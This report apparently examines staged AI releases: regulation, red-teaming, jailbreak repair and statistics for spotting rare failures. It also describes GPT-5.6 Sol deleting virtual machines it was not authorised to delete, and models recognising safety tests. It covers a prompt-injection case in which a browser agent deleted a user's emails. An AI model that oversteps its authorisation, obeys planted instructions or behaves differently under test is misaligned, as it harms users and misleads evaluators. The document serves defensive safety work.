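Secrecy makes the process hard for outsiders to judge. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials showed companies the final text but didn't let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so those companies were working largely from memory. One source said the government was in effect telling developers that they would know a new frontier model when they made one. The text had no procedure for companies to report publicly on real incidents that a model caused before its release, so if a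 model leaked or did damage during the review, other countries might not find out in time to prepare.

The administration then turned to a separate agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies voluntarily promised to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move towards lighter regulation after the June order. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days.

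US officials met the signatories of the AI accord on 3 December and set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and don't determine which people or countries receive a model first.

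### The EU code of practice

The EU doesn't require developers to stage a release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists staged access to a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one of eight examples of safety measures. Companies that sign the code promise measures that suit the risk and can withstand attack, so a company could release a model to everyone at once and still comply if its other safeguards were good enough.

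Under the code, a signatory must set out in advance its own criteria for judging whether a model's risks are acceptable, and may go ahead with a release only if the risks meet them. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, improve its safeguards, and assess the risks again. The criteria must also include a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. So a company that considers a model safe because only 200 vetted people can use it ought to ask whether the model would still be safe if outsiders got in.

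Signatories also commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorised access, including by insiders. They must do so until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from such a model.

During a limited release, signatories to the code may have to admit people they would not have chosen as customers. They must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe. A company may set the selection criteria but has to publish them. It also can't punish evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as they follow the disclosure rules and do no harm. These rules partly address the worry that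 a developer will pick friendly testers.

The European Commission says the safety chapter of the Code of Practice is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Those companies must meet the AI Act's requirements whether or not they sign the code. The requirements took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled.

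The Act treats the EU as one market, so a developer that releases a model only in Portugal has the same duties as one that releases it in all 27 countries. A 2018 EU regulation on geo-blocking also generally bars companies from refusing an online service to people because they live in another member country, with exceptions for things like films and music. A limited release in the EU may therefore have to include every member country.

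### Testing in real-world conditions under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for trials outside the laboratory, which seem to fit a regional stage. In *Article 60a*, "testing in real-world conditions" means a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A trial that satisfies the Act's conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market. The company needs a written plan covering the trial's aims, methods, monitoring, duration, location and participants.

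However, these rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Before the EU amended the Act in 2026, companies could run such trials for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose or field of use, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explained in January. Software that screens job applicants is one example. Companies could also use a regulatory sandbox, which the law firm CMS (2026) describes as a supervised environment for developing and testing AI, sometimes under real-world conditions.

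The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 60a, which extends trials outside sandboxes to AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as cars, trains and aircraft. Member countries do not have to allow these trials. A country that wants to must first adopt its own framework and notify the Commission, and the company must then agree its plan with the national authority. A carmaker might therefore be able to run a trial in one country but not in another.

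A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk in this sense merely because it is powerful. A company that launched one in Portugal couldn't avoid the duties of putting a model on the market by calling the launch a real-world test. If it built a hiring tool on the same model, it might be able to test that tool under these rules. But the trial would check whether the tool worked as intended and met the Act's requirements, and the company would learn little from it about how the public might use the chatbot.

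## Finding and studying attacks during the limited release

A developer that opens a chatbot to a limited group needs a written plan for studying attacks on it, even where no law requires one. The plan should start by defining which outcomes count as failures, because people who want to launch soon can easily find reasons to dismiss an attack they have just seen.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

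The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models OpenAI released in July, gives more weight to universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, than to single forbidden answers. A single answer may not be dangerous, and a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each exchange, the attack takes far more effort and the model does the work less well. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with problems in their own experiments.

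That definition wouldn't suit an image generator, since one convincing fake nude is enough to harm the person it depicts. For fraud, a sensible measure might be how many usable messages a scammer can get in a day before the safeguards stop them. The developer has to choose a definition for each kind of harm.

The plan should also say how often the safeguards may block honest requests, such as a nurse's question about how much paracetamol is dangerous.

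Some failures involve no attacker. An OpenAI employee authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. OpenAI grades such behaviour from 0 to 4, and level 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. Two reviewers applying that definition separately could mostly agree, which is harder with a phrase like "serious harm".

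### Recruiting and rewarding attackers

A developer should invite people to attack the model during the limited release rather than wait for criminals to try, and should give some of them more information than a real attacker would have. OpenAI let the outside testers of GPT-5.6 read its safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how its classifiers had labelled each message. This let them look for weak points much more systematically than ordinary customers could. Their success rate therefore overstates what an attacker without that information could do in the same time, though a patient one might eventually find the same weaknesses.

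Other testers should see only what a customer sees. The developer should record how long every tester worked, including those who failed, because knowing that nobody got through in 400 hours is much stronger evidence than knowing only that nobody got through. In a regional stage, some testers should be local.

Rewards can attract people the developer would not have thought to hire. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that got ChatGPT's new agent to answer all ten of the company's biology questions. The terms of a reward affect what people look for. A developer that pays for every forbidden answer will get hundreds of near-copies of the same trick, but paying only for universal jailbreaks gives people no financial reason to report other failures, such as the model writing convincing fake bank messages in Tagalog.

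The developer should also mark the accounts of people it has invited to attack the model. Otherwise it will count their attempts as ordinary misuse and overestimate misuse in countries with many bounty hunters.

### Monitoring conversations and accounts

Developers learn about uninvited attackers mostly through monitoring. OpenAI checks every GPT-5.6 conversation in two steps. A fast classifier flags text about cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. A slower reasoning model then identifies what kind of risk the flagged text poses and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. For the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as it writes. These can pause an answer while another system checks whether it is harmful.

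Checking conversations shows the developer how an attack works, including the wording, the language and which safeguard reacted. It can also reveal legitimate requests that the safeguards blocked. But it works badly when an attack is spread across conversations that each look harmless. For example, someone preparing a phishing attack might ask on different days how a company's login page works, how to write a polite message from an IT department, and how to register a web address that resembles the company's. A new employee might ask any one of these questions.

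Account-level monitoring examines an account's conversations together. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that flagged activity can trigger a review of an account's other conversations, which helps distinguish persistent attackers from security professionals who discuss the same techniques for legitimate reasons. Depending on what it finds, the company can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or ban the account. During a limited release, banning an attacker early prevents the developer from learning what they would have tried next, so the developer may prefer to wait a few days if the only danger is spam.

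An attacker can evade account-level monitoring by spreading an attack over many accounts. The opposite problem arises when a business customer puts thousands of people behind one account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier to each person's requests so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole app, but this is optional.

Privacy rules limit both kinds of monitoring. A classifier can block an answer without anyone storing the conversation, but the developer then can't reproduce the attack or check whether the block was justified. The rules limit account review more because it depends on old conversations. If the developer deletes everything after 30 days, it can't see a pattern that took two months to develop, and if a contract with a bank forbids the developer to keep anything, it may see no pattern at all. OpenAI's account reviews are subject to its terms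 on keeping and reviewing content. The company is working with business customers on detection methods that reveal less to it and on safety controls that the customers operate themselves.

A developer could make longer data retention a condition of joining the test. This is fair if the developer tells people clearly, but it will deter some attackers, hospitals and law firms. Alternatively, the developer could keep only a summary, such as the type of risk, the date and the safeguard triggered. It could then see that an account had triggered the same classifier forty times, but couldn't reproduce what the user did.

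Even with full records, the developer will undercount attacks because monitoring misses some of them. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6 per cent of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. The rate on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower. Staff should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, as far as the privacy terms allow.

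### From a report to a repair

When somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer has to reproduce it on the same version of the model with the same safeguards. One attempt isn't enough, because models don't always give the same answer, and a jailbreak that works once in 20 tries is still useful to an attacker who can try 20 times. After reproducing the jailbreak, engineers can switch the safeguards off one at a time on a private copy to find out which should have stopped it.

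The next decision is what to repair first. It depends on how much harm the answer could do, how many requests or people the attack works for, and how much the model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. To judge the last of these, the developer can put the same request to older models and to the best models that anyone can download. Four invented reports show how the ranking might come out:

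| Report | Severity | Breadth | What the new model adds | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak gets working attack code for many kinds of software | High | Wide | A lot | 1 |
| A trick gets one missing step of a dangerous laboratory procedure | High | One request | Unclear until an expert compares it with other models | 2 |
| A prompt in Swahili gets convincing fake bank messages | Medium | Wide | Little | 3 |
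| A story gets the model to swear | Low | Wide | Nothing | 4 |

The laboratory trick comes second, even though it is narrow, because waiting for the expert's answer could be harmful. The developer might block that topic completely for a few days, even though this would annoy some biologists.

A fix for a jailbreak can be as narrow as a filter for one phrase or as broad as retraining the classifier. The developer then has to test the fix by attacking it. The person who found the jailbreak should try again, since they know why it worked, and so should someone who has never seen it. Both should try rewording the jailbreak, translating it and splitting it over several messages. The developer should also rerun a large set of legitimate requests to check that the model still answers them, because it is easy to stop an attack by refusing everything that resembles it.

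Finally, the developer adds the case to the tests that every later version must pass. OpenAI does much the same with newly discovered jailbreaks. It reproduces, assesses, prioritises and fixes them, then adds them to its regular evaluations. A developer should hide some variants from the engineers who train the safeguards. If those engineers have seen every test case, a perfect score may mean only that the safeguards recognise those cases.

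### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. It had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. About 20 companies had access at first. OpenAI supplied the names and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). All the partners were based in the US, but their overseas employees could use the models too, Anews reported. Partners used the models through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while the public version of ChatGPT stayed on older models.

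Although the government had asked for the limit, OpenAI also used the preview to test its safeguards.

Much of the search for attacks took place before the limited release. OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU for automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks. It tested the best jailbreak it found using CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking safeguards switched off, Sol solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its skill. With blocking switched on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

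OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on the first day of the preview, already contains both results, so the partners had no part in finding this jailbreak or testing the repair.

Four private red-teaming organisations had started work on 3 June and continued for more than a month, including during the preview. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before the public launch. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also attacked the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs as AISI reported its findings. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often developing one in only hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's skills intact, and some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and building exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. The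 Decoder reported that AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards of the previous model, GPT-5.5.

The fall in the success rate from 10 per cent to zero applies to one attack, OpenAI's own best, and not to attacks in general. A skilled team could still find others. That team knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could watch the monitor's reasoning, so an ordinary criminal would probably need longer.

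Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests. One unnamed source told Axios that the administration had cleared the models for a broad launch. On 7 July, OpenAI announced the launch date and said it was extending the preview to users outside the US, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s powerful new model to launch publicly on July 9*. The public release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, Stan (2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first advanced American model to go through a government access process of this kind.

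### What the partners could show

OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, especially in security, where defence and attack can look alike at first. It said it wanted to learn from the preview whether honest users could still do their jobs reliably and without long delays, so that it could reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release.

Vetted partners are good subjects for that test because OpenAI knows who they are and can ask what an engineer was doing when the classifier blocked a request. The partners also do enough real work to trigger the safeguards often. To estimate the rate of wrong blocks, a developer could draw 500 blocked requests at random, remove the names, and have security experts judge each one alongside the customer's explanation. Counting complaints would be much less accurate, because many people reword the request or use another product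 instead of complaining.

At the public launch, OpenAI said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledged that this could disrupt honest users' work, and gave them an easy way to retry a request on a weaker model. The increase doesn't show whether the safeguards improved, because they may have caught many more attackers, stopped many more honest engineers, or both. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI didn't say alongside this figure how often the safeguards wrongly blocked work during the preview.

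The published figures for the monitoring system barely changed during the preview either. It caught 81.6 per cent of the difficult cybersecurity examples in the June report and 80.6 per cent in the July one, and the biology figure was the same in both. OpenAI may still have learned from the preview, since it repaired particular jailbreaks in those weeks, and those repairs might not affect this score.

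The partners' use of the model could reveal very little about attackers. Vetted users have a lot to lose from misusing a model, and a group this small would probably have included nobody intent on serious harm even without vetting. The preview was likely to produce few or no attacks whether the safeguards were strong or weak.

Partners' use of a model can indirectly help a developer study attacks. Their traffic shows what legitimate security work looks like over days and weeks, and the developer needs that comparison to recognise attackers through account-level monitoring. An attack could also come through a partner's account if an employee is dishonest or a password is stolen. But the direct evidence on attacks on GPT-5.6 came from hired red-teamers, AISI and automated search, all of which OpenAI could have arranged without giving any customers access.

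### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic opened a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers on Max, its most expensive individual plan, and put others on a waiting list. The agent could read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. Its main new risk was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in material it will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack targets the user, who may never see the instructions.

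Anthropic's red team tried 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Before Anthropic added new safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted the user's emails after reading an email that claimed this was necessary for security and needed no further confirmation. Anthropic then changed the model's instructions, added classifiers, blocked some kinds of website, and made the agent ask before risky actions such as buying something or sharing personal data. The success rate fell to 11.2 per cent. On a separate set of four attacks specific to browsers, including instructions in invisible form fields, it fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

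All these numbers come from tests that Anthropic's own red team finished before the company announced the pilot. They don't measure how often pilot users met an attack, or how often one succeeded. Anthropic wanted the pilot because its staff couldn't reproduce the variety of websites people visit and requests they make. When it opened the agent to all Max subscribers that November, it reported that about 1 per cent of attacks succeeded against its newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, in an internal test with an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. The attacks differed from those in August, so the fall from 11.2 to 1 per cent isn't a reliable measure of progress.

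An 11.2 per cent attack success rate is high for an agent that can read a person's email. That risk was easier to justify with 1,000 users, whom Anthropic advised to begin with trusted sites, than with millions. But the small group also gave criminals less reason to attack. They plant instructions on web pages in the hope that many agents will read them, and hardly anyone had this agent in August 2025. A low number of attacks on pilot users would therefore be weak evidence that attacks would stay rare once the agent was popular. A pilot of this size can quickly show whether people read the confirmation messages or just click "yes", and which ordinary sites confuse the agent.

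### Sora 2

OpenAI opened the Sora 2 app in the US and Canada on 30 September 2025. People needed an invitation, but new users received several to pass on, and the app had a million downloads in less than five days. OpenAI didn't know most of these users, and many of them wanted to see whether they could get around the app's restrictions.

The app was supposed to show a living person only if they had recorded their face and voice and agreed to let others use them. OpenAI had not applied this rule to historical figures, and users quickly made videos of dead people. Robin Williams's daughter publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of her father. After users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI and his estate announced on 16 October that the company had paused depictions of him. OpenAI also said representatives of other public figures who had died recently could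 ask it not to depict those figures.

Users did not need a jailbreak to make these videos, because OpenAI's rules allowed them. A test that counted only attacks on safeguards would have found no failure. OpenAI's list of forbidden outcomes did not cover these videos, and this gap became clear only when many people used the system to make bad jokes.

The rule for living people also failed when the app produced the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston without his agreement. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with him and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, saying it had strengthened its safeguards. In the first week, OpenAI had already given people more control over how others could use their likeness, for example by letting them keep it out of political videos. It had also promised copyright owners more control over their characters.

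The harm spread beyond the two countries where the app was available. Users posted the videos on other social networks, and websites that removed Sora's watermark soon appeared. Before the app opened in Japan, the country's government asked OpenAI not to infringe the copyright of manga and anime. By the time it opened there in late October, OpenAI had changed several of its rules. The limited release exposed real problems quickly and led to changes, but it also harmed people who had never joined it. Unlike Anthropic with its browser agent, OpenAI announced its changes without giving attack success rates from before and after, so it is hard to say how well they worked.

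### Models that recognise tests

Real use can also reveal faults that laboratory tests miss because the model treats the task as a test. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor its work. Metagaming can distort results in both directions, since a model may behave well because it expects a grade, or carelessly because it assumes that nothing in a toy environment is real.

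Several groups checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognised when it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. This difference may overstate the improvement, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70 per cent of samples. AISI tested whether Sol would sabotage safety research and found signs that it recognised the test in 3.2 per cent of cases in one version and 9 per cent in another.

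These tests examined the model's own conduct, so they don't measure how often it would recognise a red-teamer posing as a criminal, though this could happen. A typical red-team prompt asks for something seriously harmful in error-free English, while a real fraudster may paste in part of a chat log and ask for a better ending. If the model refuses red-team prompts because they look like tests, the developer will overestimate how safely it responds to real criminals.

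OpenAI found a very low rate of metagaming when it tested Sol on conversations taken from real traffic. These conversations look like ordinary use because everything before the last reply comes from ordinary use.

### Evaluating a model on real traffic

In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI takes past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removes the last reply, and has the new model write another. Software then labels the new replies for forbidden content. Because OpenAI draws the conversations at random, it can estimate how often the new model would break the rules in normal use before any customer has it. The company had already estimated these rates for GPT-5.5 from user traffic with identifying details removed, and it has since revised the method.

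OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. Overall, it expected about as many violations as with GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and bad answers about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. One of these two changes could easily be noise, because OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10 per cent of the time, and didn't correct for testing many categories.

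To check the method, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the estimates with the actual rates. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 8 or 12. Another set of estimates in the same report was typically off by a factor of 1.5, and chance couldn't explain all the errors in that set.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use other software. OpenAI had a second model imitate that software's responses, starting from the real state of the code. Asked which of two records was real, a judge chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The simulation predicted that Sol would commit more level 3 failures than GPT-5.5, such as deleting the wrong virtual machines. When OpenAI's staff used Sol for their own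 work, monitoring showed an increase of similar size, though the absolute rate stayed low. This is good evidence that the method works for a company's own engineers, but OpenAI warns that the engineers' work differs from that of outside customers.

The method is much weaker for studying attackers. OpenAI uses only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and someone planning a crime has good reason to turn that setting off. OpenAI also leaves out conversations with images. The new model writes only the last reply in each conversation, so the method misses what a real attacker would try after reading that reply. And because users made these requests to the old model, few will have asked for anything that only the new one can do.

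A developer could combine this method with a regional stage. Before opening a model in Kenya, it could run the simulation on Kenyan users' conversations with the previous model and record the rates it expects. If the rates observed in the first weeks match, the simulation becomes more credible for the next country. If misuse is three times as high as expected, the developer should look first at requests that have no counterpart in the old conversations, since they may reveal a new use that people have found for the model.

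## Calculating what a limited release can detect

A limited release may end without a serious failure because the model is safe, or because the release was too small to expose a dangerous one. Before starting, the developer can calculate how likely the release is to reveal a failure of a given rarity. If that chance is low, finding no such failure will be weak evidence of safety.

### The chance of seeing a failure

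Let p be the chance that a single conversation ends in a failure, and n the number of conversations. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If conversations are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another, all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

*chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718 and np is the expected number of failures.

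Suppose people have 200,000 conversations a day with a model for 14 days, or 2.8 million in all, and one in a million ends in a failure. There would be 2.8 failures on average, and the chance of at least one would be 94 per cent.

A model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will average one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 63 per cent, so more than a third of days would have none. In a footnote, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the average and the chance as equal.

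The developer also sees only the failures that its monitoring detects. If monitoring detects a fifth of them, the expected number of detected failures falls from 2.8 to 0.56, and the chance of detecting at least one falls to 43 per cent. The developer would then be more likely than not to report no failures, although the model had probably failed at least twice.

Conversations are not fully independent either, because someone who finds a way to make a model fail often does it again. Suppose failures come in groups of ten, each from one person. If the overall rate is still one per million, only one conversation in ten million starts a group. Even with perfect monitoring, the chance of seeing any failure in the 14 days drops from 94 to 24 per cent.

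### What a clean result rules out

If a stage produces no failures in n conversations, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. The usual way to calculate this limit is to find the failure rate p that would give only a 5 per cent chance of no failures in n conversations. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

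For 2.8 million conversations, the upper limit is about 1.07 failures per million, or about 536 failures a day if the model then has 500 million conversations a day worldwide. If monitoring noticed only a fifth of failures, the limit is five times higher, or about 2,680 a day. The true number could be zero. These limits apply only to people who use the model as the first cohort did, so the developer has to adjust them for differences in language and in how often people attack the model in another country.

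The 3/n rule assumes that staff recognise a failure the first time they see it. This is reasonable if the failure is giving instructions for a nerve agent, but less so if it is a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a more cautious calculation to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It assumed that the audit would detect a new kind once it had occurred ten times, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds.

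The audit found none. On those assumptions, that result rules out any new kind of behaviour more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, whereas the 3/n rule would have given a limit of one in 233,000. At 500 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below the one-in-35,000 limit could still occur about 14,000 times a day.

### Attackers search, adapt and share

These calculations suit failures that people run into by accident. Even a million ordinary conversations provide no evidence of how long an attacker would need to succeed, because an attacker who gets a refusal rewrites the request and tries again. One who succeeds may also post the method online.

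Attackers' effort is better measured in days than in conversations. Suppose a skilled attacker finds a universal jailbreak once per 2,000 days of effort on average. Fifty such attackers put in 700 days of effort during a 14-day stage, so the chance that they find one is 1 − e^(−0.35), or 30 per cent. After general release, 5,000 attackers would take under ten hours on average to find the first jailbreak, because together they put in 2,000 days of effort in that time. Attackers would therefore probably find no universal jailbreak during the limited release, but would probably find one on the first day of general release.

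This example assumes that the attackers are equally skilled, that they work independently, and that their effort is constant.

Differences in attackers' skill make a small stage less informative. Suppose that only one attacker in 500 can find the jailbreak, and that this expert needs four days on average. Across all attackers, that is still one jailbreak per 2,000 days of effort. A group of 5,000 attackers would include about ten experts, who would still need under ten hours to find it. But a group of fifty would probably include no expert, so its chance of finding the jailbreak in 14 days falls from 30 to 9 per cent.

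Real tests suggest that expertise matters a great deal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, on the two models where testers found any universal jailbreaks, a search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many as a random search.

Attackers who read the same forums may also repeat each other's work. If fifty attackers overlap so much that they achieve only as much as ten independent ones, the chance of finding the jailbreak falls to 7 per cent. But sharing can also speed up the search when one person finishes what another started. It does the most damage after someone finds a jailbreak, because thousands of people who could not have found it themselves can then use it.

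Attackers' effort changes over time. They may get bored or save their best methods for the general release, while a reward or a news story may draw in more attackers. When the developer fixes a jailbreak, attackers have to look for another. The effort needed also depends on the harm. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's testers needed five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

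The rate also changes between models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time needed to find biological jailbreaks rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart, so a developer can't reuse the rate it measured for its last model. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a developer should assume its new model has one too and try to estimate how long attackers will need to find it.

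Anthropic has published some of the best figures for such an estimate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked red-teamers to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions. The red-teamers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against an older set of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against a newer set.

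The rate fell by half, but the numbers are small. If the two sets were equally strong, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance about a quarter of the time.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version of the system. By the 3/n rule, the same people might still need only about 570 hours to find one. After a general release, 5,000 attackers working together would put in 1,700 hours in about 20 minutes. One group of testers can also miss jailbreaks that others find. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found one jailbreak that got an earlier version to answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version with a lot of effort and automated tools.

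### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A model's answers vary, so it may refuse a request a hundred times and then comply on the next attempt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times.

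A developer can therefore measure how close the model came to failing by repeating each question, even if the model refused every question the first time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these measurements in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in a much larger release. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce the dangerous output, then use the ten highest probabilities to calculate how quickly the maximum rises as the number of queries grows, and extend that trend to the larger release.

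The trend is a power law in the logarithm of the probability. To take invented numbers, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. These probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries would then predict serious trouble in a release a hundred times larger, even if nothing went wrong in the test.

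Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close.

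Some of the misses were very large, and the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. This improvement is useful because underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence, such as a specific recipe for chlorine gas. This takes little compute, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

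The method also assumes that later queries come from the same mix as earlier ones and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues tested it on increases of up to a thousandfold. One day with 500 million conversations is about 180 times as many as 2.8 million, but a year at that rate is about 65,000 times as many, far beyond what they tested. They suggest updating the forecast during a release to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk. In a staged release, the developer could do this every day and compare each forecast with what then happened.

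Repeating every query thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they alter a model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from that version, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition. It requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has.

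Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer that tests only one wording of each dangerous question could therefore miss most of the risk. Real users supply many wordings, which is a good reason to run a limited release as well as laboratory tests.

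*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. If one query in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extreme one, then one query in a thousand produces an extreme answer. The method needs as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's weights. But it generates the queries mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results are not estimates of how often people would meet the behaviour. A developer could use the method to compare two versions of a model, but not to predict harm to users in a particular country.

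Forecasts from real conversations can be wrong too. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misuse its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test system and the real one, which better engineering could reduce. A simulation can also miss rare failures entirely. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Besides using a larger sample, Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then adjusting the estimate to account for the extra cases.

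### Whether new kinds of attack are still appearing

The number of attacks reported during a stage depends on how many people are looking for them, so the share of reports that describe a new attack is a better guide to what the developer has yet to find. If most reports in the last week describe known attacks, the first cohort will probably find few new ones, but if half describe new attacks, the stage is too short.

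A simple estimate uses the kinds of attack that have appeared exactly once:

*chance that the next report is a new kind = kinds seen exactly once ÷ total reports*

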